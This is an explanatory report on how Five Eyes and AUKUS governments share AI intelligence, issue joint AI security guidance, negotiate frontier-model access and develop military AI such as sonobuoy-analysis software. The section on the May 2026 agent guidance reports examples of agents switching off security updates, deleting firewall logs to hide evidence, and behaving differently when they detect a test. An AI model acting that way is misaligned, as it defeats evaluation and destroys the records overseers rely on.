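# Intelligence and security cooperation on AI among small groups of states: who belongs, what they share and who is left out

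## What do governments share about AI security, and under what rules?

Governments cooperate on the security of artificial intelligence (AI) when they warn one another about hostile uses of AI, test powerful AI systems together, jointly build military AI systems or publish common advice on protecting AI systems. Much of this work happens in small groups of states that already trust one another with secrets. The best known is the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Its members have exchanged intercepted messages since the 1940s, and the habits and rules they developed for this now also apply to secret reports about AI. There are no such settled rules for access to the AI models themselves, and in 2026 the United States restricted access even for close allies.

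Arrangements between states differ first in who may join. A bilateral arrangement has two members, as in the General Security Agreement of 1961, in which the United States and the United Kingdom agreed to protect each other's classified information. Privacy International obtained the text of that agreement through a lawsuit (*Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance*, 2018). A plurilateral grouping, such as the Five Eyes, has more than two members and chooses whom to admit. A regional arrangement, such as the European Union, draws its members from one part of the world, and a universal one, such as the United Nations, is open to every state. These types overlap a good deal. The Five Eyes grew out of a bilateral agreement, and two of its members, the United States and Australia, run the Pine Gap satellite base in central Australia under a separate bilateral agreement.

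### Four things that states share

Intelligence about AI includes reports on hostile use, such as a foreign intelligence service writing malicious code with a chatbot, and on rival programmes, such as how many chips a competitor has or how good its unreleased models are. Sharing it requires the most trust, because a report can reveal its source. If a laboratory learns from a leak that someone is reading its engineers' messages, it will change how they communicate, and every partner will lose the source.

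American officials must make two findings before they give intelligence to a foreign government: that the recipient is likely to protect it adequately, and that the recipient is unlikely to use it in a way that harms US interests. Both requirements come from *Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence*, a directive of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies. The office issued it in March 2013 and made it public in October 2015, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *On Foreign Disclosure of U.S. Intelligence* (2015). Officials may make an exception for a recipient with weak safeguards if the expected benefit outweighs the damage from a likely compromise. After the Mumbai attacks of November 2008, for example, Indian agencies began to leak top-secret material from the National Security Agency (NSA),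 the American signals intelligence service, and the NSA then cut the supply, according to leaked NSA papers in The Intercept's *The Powerful Global Spy Alliance You Never Knew Existed* (2018).

A partner with access to a powerful model can use its abilities, so whoever grants access has to consider what the partner will do with them as well as whether it will keep secrets. American intelligence rules separate "disclosure", which means showing a foreign official something without leaving a copy, from "release", which means handing over a copy to keep. The same distinction applies to AI models. A developer can at any time cut off a British tester who sends questions to a model on the developer's own servers, but nobody can take back the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained system, once the tester has received them. Test results are also sensitive, because a detailed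 account of how evaluators got round a model's safeguards is a set of instructions for doing it again.

Under the ODNI directive, only government officials may decide to release intelligence, but the most capable AI models belong to companies, so a government that promises an ally access to one is promising something it does not own. The bodies that test these models, chiefly the British AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), therefore depend on the developers as well as on each other.

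Sharing military AI technology, which Pillar II of the AUKUS partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States covers, requires trust over years and across whole industries. The recipient may put the code into its own weapons, give contractors access to it and later want to sell the result. In an early agreement between the American and British chiefs of staff, published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian, the Americans promised not to show British military information to any third nation without British consent, and to put it into production only for military purposes. The industrial annex to the 1961 agreement barred firms that a third country owned, controlled or influenced from winning classified contracts unless the releasing government made an exception. Today US export law also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national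 as an export, even inside the United States (a "deemed export"). Classified military information also falls outside the ODNI directive and has its own disclosure policy, so a single AI project can need two sets of permissions.

Public security guidance requires the least trust in its readers. Anyone may use an advisory on how to protect an AI system from tampering, and it contains nothing that its authors mind an adversary seeing. But a hospital in a country outside the group has to trust that the agencies behind the advice have not left out a weakness they would like to exploit.

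### Why access to frontier models became a security question

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model can be at the frontier one year and ordinary the next. A general-purpose model is built for many tasks, such as drafting letters, solving mathematical problems and writing software. A model that writes software well can also read it well, and so can find mistakes that would let an intruder in.

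This ability made a commercial product important to security services. Banks, hospitals and ministries around the world run much of the same software, so a flaw in one widely used component affects all of them. Whoever finds the flaw can use the same discovery to repair it or exploit it. Defenders have to install the repair on every machine, because an attacker needs only one that they missed. A few weeks' head start with a better model therefore helps a country's defenders a great deal. A country without that head start depends on someone else to find the flaws in its software before attackers do, and to be willing to report them.

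Signals intelligence services also have an interest in attack. *The National Security Agency* (2013), the NSA's own account of how it works, describes identifying vulnerabilities in how foreign targets communicate and then matching its collection to them. An ally with a frontier model could do more of this itself, against targets it chose. In 2026, the American AI company Anthropic took a defensive approach with Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations its Mythos models to find and fix software flaws. Any such programme needs a list of trusted partners, and governments and companies disagree about who belongs on it.

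### How one report reaches a foreign reader

A hypothetical case helps explain the rules for sharing secrets. Suppose the NSA intercepts messages showing a hostile intelligence service using a frontier model to search for flaws in power station control software. Britain and Japan both want the NSA's report because they run the same software.

An NSA official first classifies the report as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, based on the damage its exposure would do. US regulations, in the eCFR's *Identification and Markings*, require standard and conspicuous markings on classified information. The official marks the whole document and each paragraph separately, and these markings determine what can be shared later.

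A releasability marking appears next to the level of secrecy and names the countries whose officials may read the text. The *Intelligence Community Authorized Classification and Control Markings Register and Manual* (2013) sets out these markings. It was produced by CAPCO, the office that kept the US agencies' official list. "REL TO USA, GBR" allows release to Britain but to no other foreign country. "FVEY" stands for the Five Eyes as a group. "NOFORN" bars all foreigners unless the originator gives permission. "RELIDO" is more permissive and lets an authorised disclosure official decide on foreign release without consulting the originator. Since June 2010, US agencies have treated new reports that carry no control marking the same way.

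A whole document can be shared only with countries that may see every part of it. If the paragraph on the power stations is open to the Five Eyes and Japan, but the paragraph on the intercepted channel is open only to the Five Eyes, then the whole report is open only to the Five Eyes. One NOFORN paragraph would close it to the British as well, even though they may read everything else in it.

If a report's marking does not already permit release, anyone who wants to share it must ask the agency that produced it. Designated officials there apply the two tests of protection and harmless use. They should normally answer a routine request within seven working days, and they must explain any refusal in writing. The requester may then propose different wording. If the agencies still disagree, the Director of National Intelligence decides.

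Once the report reaches London, the 1961 agreement requires the British to give it a classification at least as protective as the American one, use it only for the purpose for which they received it, and show it to no third government without American consent. Officials call the last requirement the third-party rule. It is one form of originator control, the principle that the service that supplied the intelligence decides who else may see it. The agreement has two versions of the rule, a longer one in an exchange of letters and a stricter one in an annex, and Privacy International points out that the two governments have since amended the agreement. The exact wording now in force is not public.

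A British official who wants to warn Tokyo therefore has to ask the NSA first. A further marking, "ORCON" (for "originator controlled"), extends the principle to the Americans. Recipients of an ORCON report may pass it on only to readers on the original distribution list and to certain bodies named in the rules. They need the originator's permission to share it with anyone else, even another part of the US government.

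When governments cannot share a full report, they usually share a sanitised version. ODNI tells agencies to separate, where feasible, what they can release from what they cannot. One way to do this is with a tearline, which divides the full account above it from a version below it that protects the source. From the lower version, Japan might learn that a hostile service is probing a particular control system and which flaw to repair, but not how anybody found out. With more detail removed, the same warning can go to the companies that run the power stations, or to everyone as public guidance. Each step reaches more readers but removes some of the evidence, so a Japanese engineer who reads only that a threat exists has to trust the American assessment without being able to check it.

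Originator control protects sources and can also protect people. Privacy International cites the case of Maher Arar. Canada produced inaccurate intelligence about him that later reached the United States, where officials detained him for 12 days and then sent him to Syria, where he was tortured. Firm limits on who may receive a report, and for what purpose, make such misuse less likely. But some governments have counted their own oversight bodies as third parties. A parliamentary committee would then need a foreign agency's consent to examine the intelligence that agency had sent, and foreign agencies seldom have a reason to agree. Privacy International proposes an explicit exemption for overseers in both countries. That seems a modest change, since overseers can work under the same secrecy rules as the services they examine.

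### The Five Eyes and the circles around them

The Five Eyes began with the United States and Britain, which had worked together on enemy codes during the Second World War. On 5 March 1946 they signed an agreement to continue, which was first called BRUSA and later UKUSA. NSA's *UKUSA Agreement Release* presents the signing as reaffirming their wartime cooperation. The text stayed secret for decades, and the British file, The National Archives' *British-US Communication Intelligence Agreement* (1946), was opened on 25 June 2010.

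NSA's *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Agreement* (1945), a declassified draft from November of that year, called for the two countries to exchange everything from raw intercepts to finished translations without restriction, with exceptions kept to an absolute minimum. They would also share methods and techniques, but either could withhold some when its special interests required, provided it told the other what kind of thing it was withholding. The signed pact, as quoted by Newsday, had each side supply its product "without request and as a matter of routine". The American rule for other foreign governments is nearly the opposite, because somebody must find a benefit to the United States before anything is shared.

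The draft also barred both parties from revealing the agreement's existence to any third party. Each needed the other's consent to work with a third party on such intelligence. The Dominions, as the self-governing countries of the British Commonwealth were then called, were neither parties to the agreement nor third parties. The Americans were to deal with them through London, except for Canada, which they could approach directly after hearing London's views.

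Canada, Australia and New Zealand joined through that opening, with Britain sponsoring their entry, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Intelligence partnerships* (2022). Accounts differ on the dates. The NSA gives 1948 for Canada and 1956 for Australia and New Zealand, while Battersby and Ball (2023), in *The Phantom Eye*, a history of New Zealand's part, put the formal expansion to all three in 1956. The historians they review disagree about why New Zealand was admitted. Some point to its wartime work on Japanese naval signals. John Ferris, the authorised historian of the British signals agency GCHQ, sees little more than courtesy to an old Dominion. Battersby and Ball doubt that New Zealand could collect much in 1956 that the other four could not, and argue that it became more useful later because it was already a member.

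The Five Eyes has been described as more an arrangement between intelligence organisations than an alliance between nations. It has expanded from signals intelligence to every kind of intelligence, law enforcement and now AI. How it works today is harder to document. When Privacy International sued for the current text of the agreement, it received appendices dating no later than 1961.

The Five Eyes also cooperate with other states in looser groups, and most of what outsiders know about these groups comes from leaked documents. The NSA has confirmed only a broad outline. In 2013 it said that it worked with well over 30 nations and that a coalition of as many as 14 had supplied signals intelligence for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, but it did not name the countries.

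| Circle | Members besides the Five Eyes | Purpose | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine Eyes | Denmark, France, the Netherlands, Norway | Signals intelligence for the war in Afghanistan, from 2009 | Leaked |
| Fourteen Eyes, or SIGINT Seniors Europe | Belgium, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Sweden | The Soviet military from 1982; terrorism after 2001 | Leaked |
| SIGINT Seniors Pacific | South Korea, Singapore and Thailand; France and India by 2013 | Terrorism, from 2005 | Leaked |

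The Fourteen, Nine and Five Eyes are less neatly ranked in the leaked papers than their names suggest. Nine Eyes was the early form of a wartime coalition, which added European members until its list matched that of the Fourteen Eyes. The Fourteen Eyes is a standing group whose agencies meet every year and exchange intercepts on agreed subjects over their own network. Nothing in those papers shows that its nine European members have the routine, unrequested exchange that the 1946 agreement set up. An internal NSA text published by EFF (2014), an American digital-rights group, lists the nine as "Third Party partners", a rank below the "Second Parties", the NSA's term for its four closest allies. The paragraph containing that list has its own releasability marking.

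Countries sometimes stay out by choice. According to a March 2007 NSA document published by The Intercept, Japan turned down a place in the Pacific group because it judged the risk of its membership becoming known too high.

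## What do the Five Eyes countries do together on AI?

Most of the Five Eyes countries' visible cooperation on AI is published advice. Since November 2023 their cyber security agencies have issued at least seven joint documents on AI, some of them with agencies from other countries. In August 2026 their interior ministers made a commitment about access to frontier models. The US Congress has also told the Pentagon to coordinate military AI with allies, though it did not say which ones. There is very little public evidence about what the five exchange in secret.

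### Three groups that share a name

"Five Eyes" can refer to three groups of officials. The intelligence services exchange secret reports under rules that grew out of the 1946 agreement. The cyber security agencies advise governments and businesses on protecting their computers. The home affairs and security ministers meet as the Five Country Ministerial, which deals with matters such as borders, terrorism and organised crime.

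Press reports often treat the Five Eyes ministers' meeting, the cyber agencies and the intelligence alliance as one body. Deccan Chronicle's *Five Eyes Nations Discuss AI To Combat Terrorism, Organised Crime* (2026), a report on the ministers' meeting in Sydney, describes the Five Eyes as an "intelligence-sharing group". Two months earlier, the heads of the cyber agencies had issued a warning about AI. Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber* (2026) and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* both credited it to the intelligence alliance.

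The mistake is understandable. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement on the AI shift* lists the parent organisations of the six officials who signed that warning, and five of them work for signals intelligence services. The sixth headed the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian body. The agencies also use the Five Eyes label themselves. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) used the releasability marking FVEY when it described a document on its public website as "Five Eyes (FVEY) guidance". Still, the cyber agencies write for the public, so what they publish is weak evidence of what their parent services tell one another.

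### Who signs the joint guidance

The British National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and CISA published the first of the joint documents, guidelines for companies that build AI systems, in November 2023. The guidelines cover security in design, development, deployment and operation, and apply to all AI systems, not just frontier models. CISA (2023) counted 23 organisations behind them, from 18 countries according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* (2023). NCSC's *UK develops new global guidelines AI security* lists the signatories, and UKAuthority's *UK government backs guidelines for secure AI* also names the countries.

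Two months later the Australians led a guide for organisations that use AI. It covers six threats, including data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the material a system learns from, and theft of the model itself (CISA, 2024). The NSA then led two more technical documents. The first, announced in CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), is for organisations that run AI systems made by somebody else. The second, NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), covers the data that AI systems learn from and work with. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommends it to groups including defence contractors and the owners of national security systems.

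A December 2025 guide covers AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment in places such as power stations. Beard (2025) reported its release in *CISA and partners release guidance on integrating artificial intelligence for operational technology*, and Government Technology listed the partners. The last two documents, on AI agents and on the wider threat to business, came out in May and June 2026.

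| Date | Subject | Led by | Countries that signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26–27 November 2023 | Building secure AI systems | UK, with the US | 18: the five, Chile, Czechia, Estonia, France, Germany, Israel, Italy, Japan, Nigeria, Norway, Poland, Singapore, South Korea |
| 23 January 2024 | Using AI systems securely | Australia | 11: the five, Germany, Israel, Japan, Norway, Singapore, Sweden |
| 15 April 2024 | Running AI systems made by others | US (NSA) | The five |
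| 22 May 2025 | Protecting AI data | US (NSA) | 4: Australia, New Zealand, UK, US |
| 3 December 2025 | AI in operational technology | US (CISA) and Australia | 7: the five, Germany, the Netherlands |
| 1 May 2026 | AI agents | Australia | The five |
| 22 June 2026 | AI and cyber risk, for business leaders | Joint statement | The five |

The table may not be complete. For example, the Australian agency also lists a guide to risks in AI supply chains among its own publications.

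Only three of the seven documents come from exactly the five countries, so it is misleading to speak of a Five Eyes series. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) does so, counting the guidance on agents as the third instalment after the documents of November 2023 and April 2024. But 13 other countries also signed the November 2023 document.

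Neither secrecy nor membership of the looser intelligence circles around the Five Eyes explains why some documents have more signatories than others. All seven documents are public, and Germany and the Netherlands signed the one on operational technology, a subject at least as sensitive as the handling of training data. Chile, Israel, Japan and Nigeria have each signed at least one document, but none appears in the leaked membership lists of those circles. Belgium, Denmark and Spain have signed none, although they belong to one of the circles, the Fourteen Eyes.

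The number of signatory countries fell at first from 18 to 11 and then to five, but the December 2025 guide broke that trend. The lead agency is a slightly better predictor of who signs. The NSA led two documents, neither with a signatory from outside the five, whereas the first British-led document had 18 countries. But two documents are too few to establish a pattern, and the Australians have led one guide with 11 countries and another with five. The signatory lists show no clear rule for choosing partners. Most likely, the lead agency asks the counterparts it already works with on a subject, and some of them are ready to sign in time.

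Canada's absence in May 2025 is further evidence of this. The NSA named agencies from the other four countries as co-signatories of that month's advice on protecting data. Canada signed the documents before and after it, and had no obvious reason to object to this one. Germany has signed three of the seven documents, more than any other country outside the Five Eyes.

It makes little difference which agencies are on these lists. A co-signing agency probably gets to comment on a draft, but hospitals in Belgium and Canada can read the finished text on the same day.

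### The May 2026 guidance on AI agents

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending emails or changing files, with little human supervision. Six agencies wrote the five countries' advice on agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). Two of them, CISA and the NSA, are from the United States, and the other four are from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, one from each. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services* and CISA (2026) list the same six agencies.

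The agencies sort the risks into five categories. One is privilege risk, which arises when an agent has more access than its job requires. In the agencies' example, a company lets an agent approve purchases and gives it wide access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses and gains all of the agent's permissions. The attacker can then alter contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent took every step.

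Design and configuration risks come from how an organisation sets the system up. It may check an agent's permissions only at start-up, so the agent keeps acting on an approval that should have lapsed. Poor separation between systems then lets an intruder move from one agent to the next.

Behaviour risks arise when agents do something their owners did not intend. An agent told to keep a server running as much as possible might switch off security updates, because updates require restarts. Attackers can exploit agents that follow instructions too literally. In another of the agencies' examples, a malicious employee asks an agent to install a security patch and also "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the evidence. The agencies include deception in this category too, and note that some agents behave differently when they appear to detect a test.

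Structural risks appear when an organisation connects several agents. If one agent produces a false answer and the next relies on it, the error can spread. Accountability risks concern tracing a mistake after it happens. If one agent planned a payment, another retrieved the records and a third sent the money, investigators may not be able to tell which one caused the mistake.

The agencies' main advice is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also advise organisations to start small and give an agent more autonomy only as evaluations justify it. A person should approve any action where a mistake would have serious consequences, and the designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions those are. Each agent should have its own cryptographic identity, with credentials that expire when the job ends.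 Somebody should review an agent's request to delete logs before it is carried out.

Much of this advice is ordinary cyber security, as the agencies say, and they want organisations to manage AI within their existing security frameworks. None of it appears to depend on secret intelligence. The main benefit of issuing it jointly is probably that a supplier who sells in all five countries gets one set of expectations instead of five.

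It is less clear whether organisations can follow this advice. The agencies observe that agents already work in critical infrastructure and defence, where few tasks are low-risk. They tell organisations to rely on continuous evaluation, but concede that gaps in today's methods make it "nearly impossible" to reliably validate an agent's security. Crowell & Moring cite a forecast by the research firm Gartner that the average Fortune 500 company will run 150,000 agents within two years. Only 13% of organisations believe they have adequate governance for them.

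### The warning of June 2026

Seven weeks later, on 22 June, the heads of the same six agencies addressed company boards and executives in *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). They predicted that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. They reasoned that AI shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation, which leaves defenders less time to install a fix.

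The agency heads asked leaders to connect fewer systems to the outside world, install security updates faster, deal with old systems that no longer receive updates, tighten control over who can log in, and rehearse for a break-in. They admitted that none of this was new, but they wanted it done sooner.

The statement's forecast is hard to check because the agency heads did not define what would happen within months, name a model or publish a test result. Readers have to trust that the agencies know more than they can disclose. Unnamed officials gave Axios part of the background, saying that Chinese and Japanese developers had narrowed the gap with leading American developers faster than intelligence agencies had anticipated.

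The June statement also conflicts somewhat with the guidance on agents, in which the agencies told organisations in May to keep agents away from sensitive work. In the statement, the agencies' leaders urged defenders to use AI as quickly as attackers do, to find flaws and detect intruders. Both are sensitive tasks, and an agent that repairs flaws needs the power to change important systems. An organisation could follow both documents by letting AI search for flaws and propose repairs while a person approves each change, but this would be slower than full automation, and the June statement was mainly about the need for speed.

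The agency heads did not say who would supply defenders with the best models. This mattered because earlier that month a US order had cut off nationals of the other four countries from Anthropic's newest models. A day after the joint statement, New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre announced in *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026) that it "is accessing frontier AI models" and working with their providers. It did not name the models. It also did not mention any help from its Five Eyes partners in getting them, which suggests that it dealt with the companies directly.

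### What the interior ministers agreed in August 2026

Access did come up when the ministers met in Sydney on 25 and 26 August. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, told reporters that the "massive acceleration in the capacity to cause harm" through AI had dominated the talks, according to Deccan Chronicle. The British summary, *Five Country Ministerial Communiqué 2026* (2026), lists AI and national security as one of the meeting's five priorities.

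*Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026), published by the Australian Department of Home Affairs, contains the full communiqué. In it, the ministers "committed" to work more closely with industry, "including enabling timely access to frontier models" for secure innovation and stronger cyber security. They only "discussed" which characteristics of a model might call for additional government scrutiny. They also "shared lessons" from national AI tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through an imaginary crisis to see how they would respond. Because the exercises were national, the communiqué is not evidence that the five countries have rehearsed an AI crisis together.

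The commitment on access is the most important of these and the vaguest. The ministers did not say who would get access, to which models or how soon. They also have limited power to deliver it. Companies own the models, and the US Commerce Department had imposed the controls in June, but the American minister in Sydney was Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security. The commitment is best read as a statement that all five governments, including the American one, accept access as a shared aim. An ally could quote it in a future dispute but could not enforce it.

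The discussion of scrutiny could matter more in the long run. If the five countries agreed on which abilities make a model dangerous enough to review, developers could plan for the review and allies could anticipate restrictions. But the ministers published no criteria and did not say they had agreed on any. It is also unclear whether "additional government scrutiny" would mean a request for test results, a ban on release or something in between.

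Elsewhere in the communiqué, the ministers treated AI as a tool of crime. They attributed the growth of online fraud largely to AI and to more dispersed criminal networks, and noted that terrorists can use AI for propaganda and planning attacks. The forum has traditionally dealt with these subjects, and the ministers promised more familiar kinds of cooperation on them, such as joint assessments of new threats and partnerships with the countries where scam centres operate.

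### The Five AIs Act

Members of the US Congress have tried to give the Five Eyes a formal role in military AI. In November 2023, Representative Mike Gallagher introduced a bill to create a "Five AIs Strategic Artificial Intelligence Working Group". According to DefenseScoop's *New legislation seeks to help Five Eyes alliance jointly accelerate artificial intelligence* (2023), he wanted to keep adversaries, above all the Chinese Communist Party, from turning AI into a weapon. The following May, Senators Jacky Rosen and Ted Budd introduced a Senate version, the *Five AIs Act 2024* (2024).

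The Senate bill would have given the Secretary of Defense 90 days to set up the group, in coordination with the Director of National Intelligence. Its members would have compared the AI systems the five countries use in military and intelligence operations and looked for ways to make those systems work together. They would also have tested AI systems on the countries' combined data, including classified data, and written a common strategy for developing and using them. The Pentagon would have had to report to Congress every six months.

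The bill invited the members of the Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council, which the US intelligence community's inspector general and the equivalent officials in the other four countries founded in 2017. The members were an odd choice of foreign partners because they oversee intelligence services and do not build or buy military software. The sponsors may have picked the council simply because it was a five-country body that already had a charter.

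Neither bill became law. LegiScan's *US HB6425* (2023) shows that the House version went to three committees, and AIP's *Five AIs Act* (2024) records no action on the Senate version after its introduction. In 2024 Representative Nick LaLota proposed a broader version of the idea, a "Multilateral Artificial Intelligence Working Group" for US allies and partners, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 118–36*. Congress then put a similar clause into the annual defence authorisation act, which became law on 23 December 2024, according to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2025 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025).

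That clause is section 1087, which AGORA's *Establishment of Department of Defense working group on multilateral artificial intelligence coordination* reproduces. The section does not mention the Five Eyes. The Secretary of Defense decides which allies to invite, so the group could include Japan and leave out New Zealand. Much of the group's work is the same as in the Senate bill, including a shared strategy and systems that can exchange intelligence. But the clause covers only defence operations, while the bill also covered intelligence, and the Director of National Intelligence has no role.

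Congress kept a provision that allies should like, which requires the Secretary to "seek to ensure" that technical data from a joint project fall under the export laws of the member that produced them, and not those of any other member. If Australian engineers improved a ship-recognition program, for instance, Australia would decide who else could have it. This resembles originator control but is weaker, because the Secretary has only to try to secure this outcome.

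The Pentagon had until March 2025 to set up the group, whose mandate runs until 30 September 2028 unless the Secretary extends it. It is unclear what the Pentagon has done with the group. The law allowed the Secretary to designate an existing group instead of creating one. Congress also dropped the six-monthly reports that the Senate bill would have required, so outsiders have no regular way to learn who belongs to the group or what it has produced.

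### Secret exchanges about AI

The five intelligence services almost certainly share secret reports about AI, since their routine exchange is not limited to particular technologies, but there is little direct evidence of this. In the June statement, the agency heads called their cyber security partnership "deep and transparent" and said the way they share threat information was critical to their collective security. They did not say how much of that information concerns AI, or whether it includes estimates of what foreign models can do. The Senate bill would have required the Pentagon to evaluate "existing joint efforts by the Five Eyes countries" on similar tasks, so its sponsors evidently thought there might be some.

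It is also not known whether the five countries share the results of secret tests on frontier models. These results would help New Zealand or Canada a good deal, because an agency that cannot test a model itself could still learn what to defend against. The oversight council's members are better placed than the public to find out, though the third-party rule may hinder them in some countries.

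## How do defence groupings develop military AI together?

Three of the Five Eyes countries build military AI together through AUKUS, the defence partnership that Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced in September 2021. Pillar I is a plan to equip Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. Pillar II develops other advanced technology, which the Australian Department of Defence lists as quantum technology, cyber, electronic warfare, undersea warfare, hypersonic weapons, and autonomy and AI. The best-documented AI product of Pillar II is software that helps aircrews find submarines. American and Australian aircraft have carried versions of it, but in June 2026 the British were still waiting to fly it. Larger groupings, such as NATO, agree on principles and buy finished products.

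### Listening for submarines from a P-8A

Patrol aircraft hunt submarines by dropping sonobuoys, floating devices that listen underwater and radio the sound back. The crew must then distinguish a submarine from the noise of waves, whales and merchant ships. An aircraft can drop many buoys, so its operators may receive more sound than they can examine closely. All three AUKUS countries use the Boeing P-8A Poseidon for this work, so software written for one fleet should need little change for the others.

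In December 2023 the three AUKUS defence ministers said they had demonstrated common AI algorithms for processing each nation's sonobuoy data and would deploy them on the P-8A and other systems, as reported in MarineLink's *AUKUS Defense Ministers Agree to Bolster Security*. Britain's defence laboratory, Dstl (2023), announced that British-supplied algorithms had processed data on US patrol aircraft for the first time. In March 2025 the partners tested new versions against each other in Black Widow, a US Navy exercise. That July the algorithms flew on an Australian P-8A for the first time, during the exercise Talisman Sabre, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AI takes flight on Talisman Sabre* (2025).

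The governments have not fully published how they divide the work, but some of it is known. Britain supplied early algorithms, which Dstl developed with British industry. The United States provided the aircraft that first used them and the exercise that compared later versions. Australia provided the P-8A and crew for the 2025 flight, and a branch of its navy led the accelerated development before it. The British government now describes the algorithms as the work of all three countries, so the early British software has probably become one part of a shared set.

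The partners have to share data before they can build such software together. A model that classifies underwater sounds typically learns from recordings already labelled with their source. Three navies can supply recordings of more vessels, in more kinds of water, than one. But the recordings are sensitive even among the Five Eyes because, as the Australian Naval Institute explains, they reveal what a country can detect, where it has placed its buoys and which vessels it is tracking. Michael Horowitz, then a senior Pentagon official, said the new algorithm lets the partners "access and process sonobuoy data from each other's sonobuoys".

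The partners also have to share the models. An ally that runs a model on its own aircraft needs a working copy, and an adversary who obtained that copy could test which submarine sounds the model misses. The partners are building an "AI Toolbox" to train, retrain and share models quickly, according to a ministerial answer to the UK Parliament, *AUKUS* (2026). The toolbox is based on a project arrangement for "resilient and autonomous" AI that they signed in 2024.

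Test results are the third thing they share. The partners need them to tell which country's version works best and what to fix. They are also useful to a country that has not yet installed the software, such as Britain. Asked in June 2026 whether the AI had flown on Royal Air Force P-8s, the defence minister Luke Pollard replied that Britain planned to fly it "in the future" and was meanwhile receiving data and lessons from its partners' flights (UK Parliament, *Boeing P-8*, 2026). He did not say when Britain would fly it or why it had not done so already. The Royal Australian Air Force also states that the algorithms are not yet on British aircraft. Britain supplied early algorithms, but two and a half years after Dstl's announcement it had not flown the joint ones on its own P-8s.

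The Australian flight showed that the software could run live in the aircraft's systems, with an ordinary squadron operating it. Wing Commander Kate Conroy, who led the work on responsible use of AI, called it "a helper, not a decider" and said the operators were always in control. Officials say the models are designed to locate and identify adversaries faster than human operators could alone, but they have not released detection rates, false alarm counts or a comparison with an unaided crew. False alarms matter because a crew that keeps chasing fishing boats may lose the submarine. The governments have good reason to keep such figures secret, but outsiders cannot tell from the exercise how much the AI helped.

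### The trials of 2023 to 2026

The sonobuoy software is one of several AI and autonomy projects. The first trials, in 2023, used a swarm of AI-enabled machines from the three countries, according to an answer to the UK Parliament. The Australian Department of Defence describes most of the later trials.

| Date | Place or exercise | What the partners tried |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | United Kingdom | Machines from all three countries detected and tracked military targets as a swarm |
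| October 2023 | South Australia | A second AI demonstration |
| October 2024 | Jervis Bay, Australia, and off the US coast | Operators in Australia and the United States controlled uncrewed systems near each other's shores |
| March 2025 | Black Widow, a US Navy exercise | New versions of the submarine-finding algorithms |
| July 2025 | Talisman Sabre, Australia | The algorithms flew on a P-8A; AI-equipped air, land and sea vehicles opposed a simulated landing |
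| Late 2025 | Australia's east coast | More than 200 people tested about 30 new systems |
| March 2026 | Salisbury Plain, United Kingdom | Drones exchanged data through a shared command hub; early versions of the AI Toolbox |
| July 2026 | Rim of the Pacific, Hawaii | Undersea vehicles practised protecting seabed infrastructure |

Most of these trials tested whether three forces could use one another's machines and data. At Talisman Sabre, for example, operators in Australia steered a large British underwater vehicle in British waters. Such sharing is useful in a war, but the countries may still have designed their machines separately. UK Defence Journal's *AUKUS Pillar Two lacks focus and delivery say MPs* reports an objection from Fred Thomas, a member of the British House of Commons Defence Committee. He said that calling such exercises a success lowered expectations, because the original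 ambition was to develop new equipment jointly.

The sonobuoy algorithms count as joint development by Thomas's standard, as do the models that the three countries built together and put on robotic vehicles to disrupt the simulated landing. The swarm trials are harder to judge because the published descriptions leave out who wrote the software.

The AUKUS partners plan more joint software. The Royal Navy's *AUKUS nations to build on last year's successes as they look ahead* (2026) lists a common approach to command-and-control software, a shared baseline for autonomous equipment and a test environment that simulates real operations. These may matter more than a robot swarm, because if each country keeps its own control software, engineers have to reconnect the systems for every exercise.

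### How much has Pillar II delivered?

Officials and critics agree on most of the facts but disagree about what counts as delivery. David Nockels, who runs Pillar II in the Australian defence department, said it "could not be further from the truth" that the partners had delivered nothing in five years. In the department's *AUKUS (Advanced Capabilities) Webinar* in June 2026, he pointed to the trials and said much of the other work is classified.

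Secrecy is a fair defence against public criticism of Pillar II, but people with more access have also been critical. Sir Stephen Lovegrove, who reviewed AUKUS for the British prime minister, told the Defence Committee in November 2025 that Pillar II had included too many ideas for his comfort (House of Commons Defence Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). He said the partners had since narrowed it to about four areas, which he could not name because he believed they were classified, and were waiting for an American review to finish. Among the few areas where he said the countries had made progress, he singled out sonobuoys.

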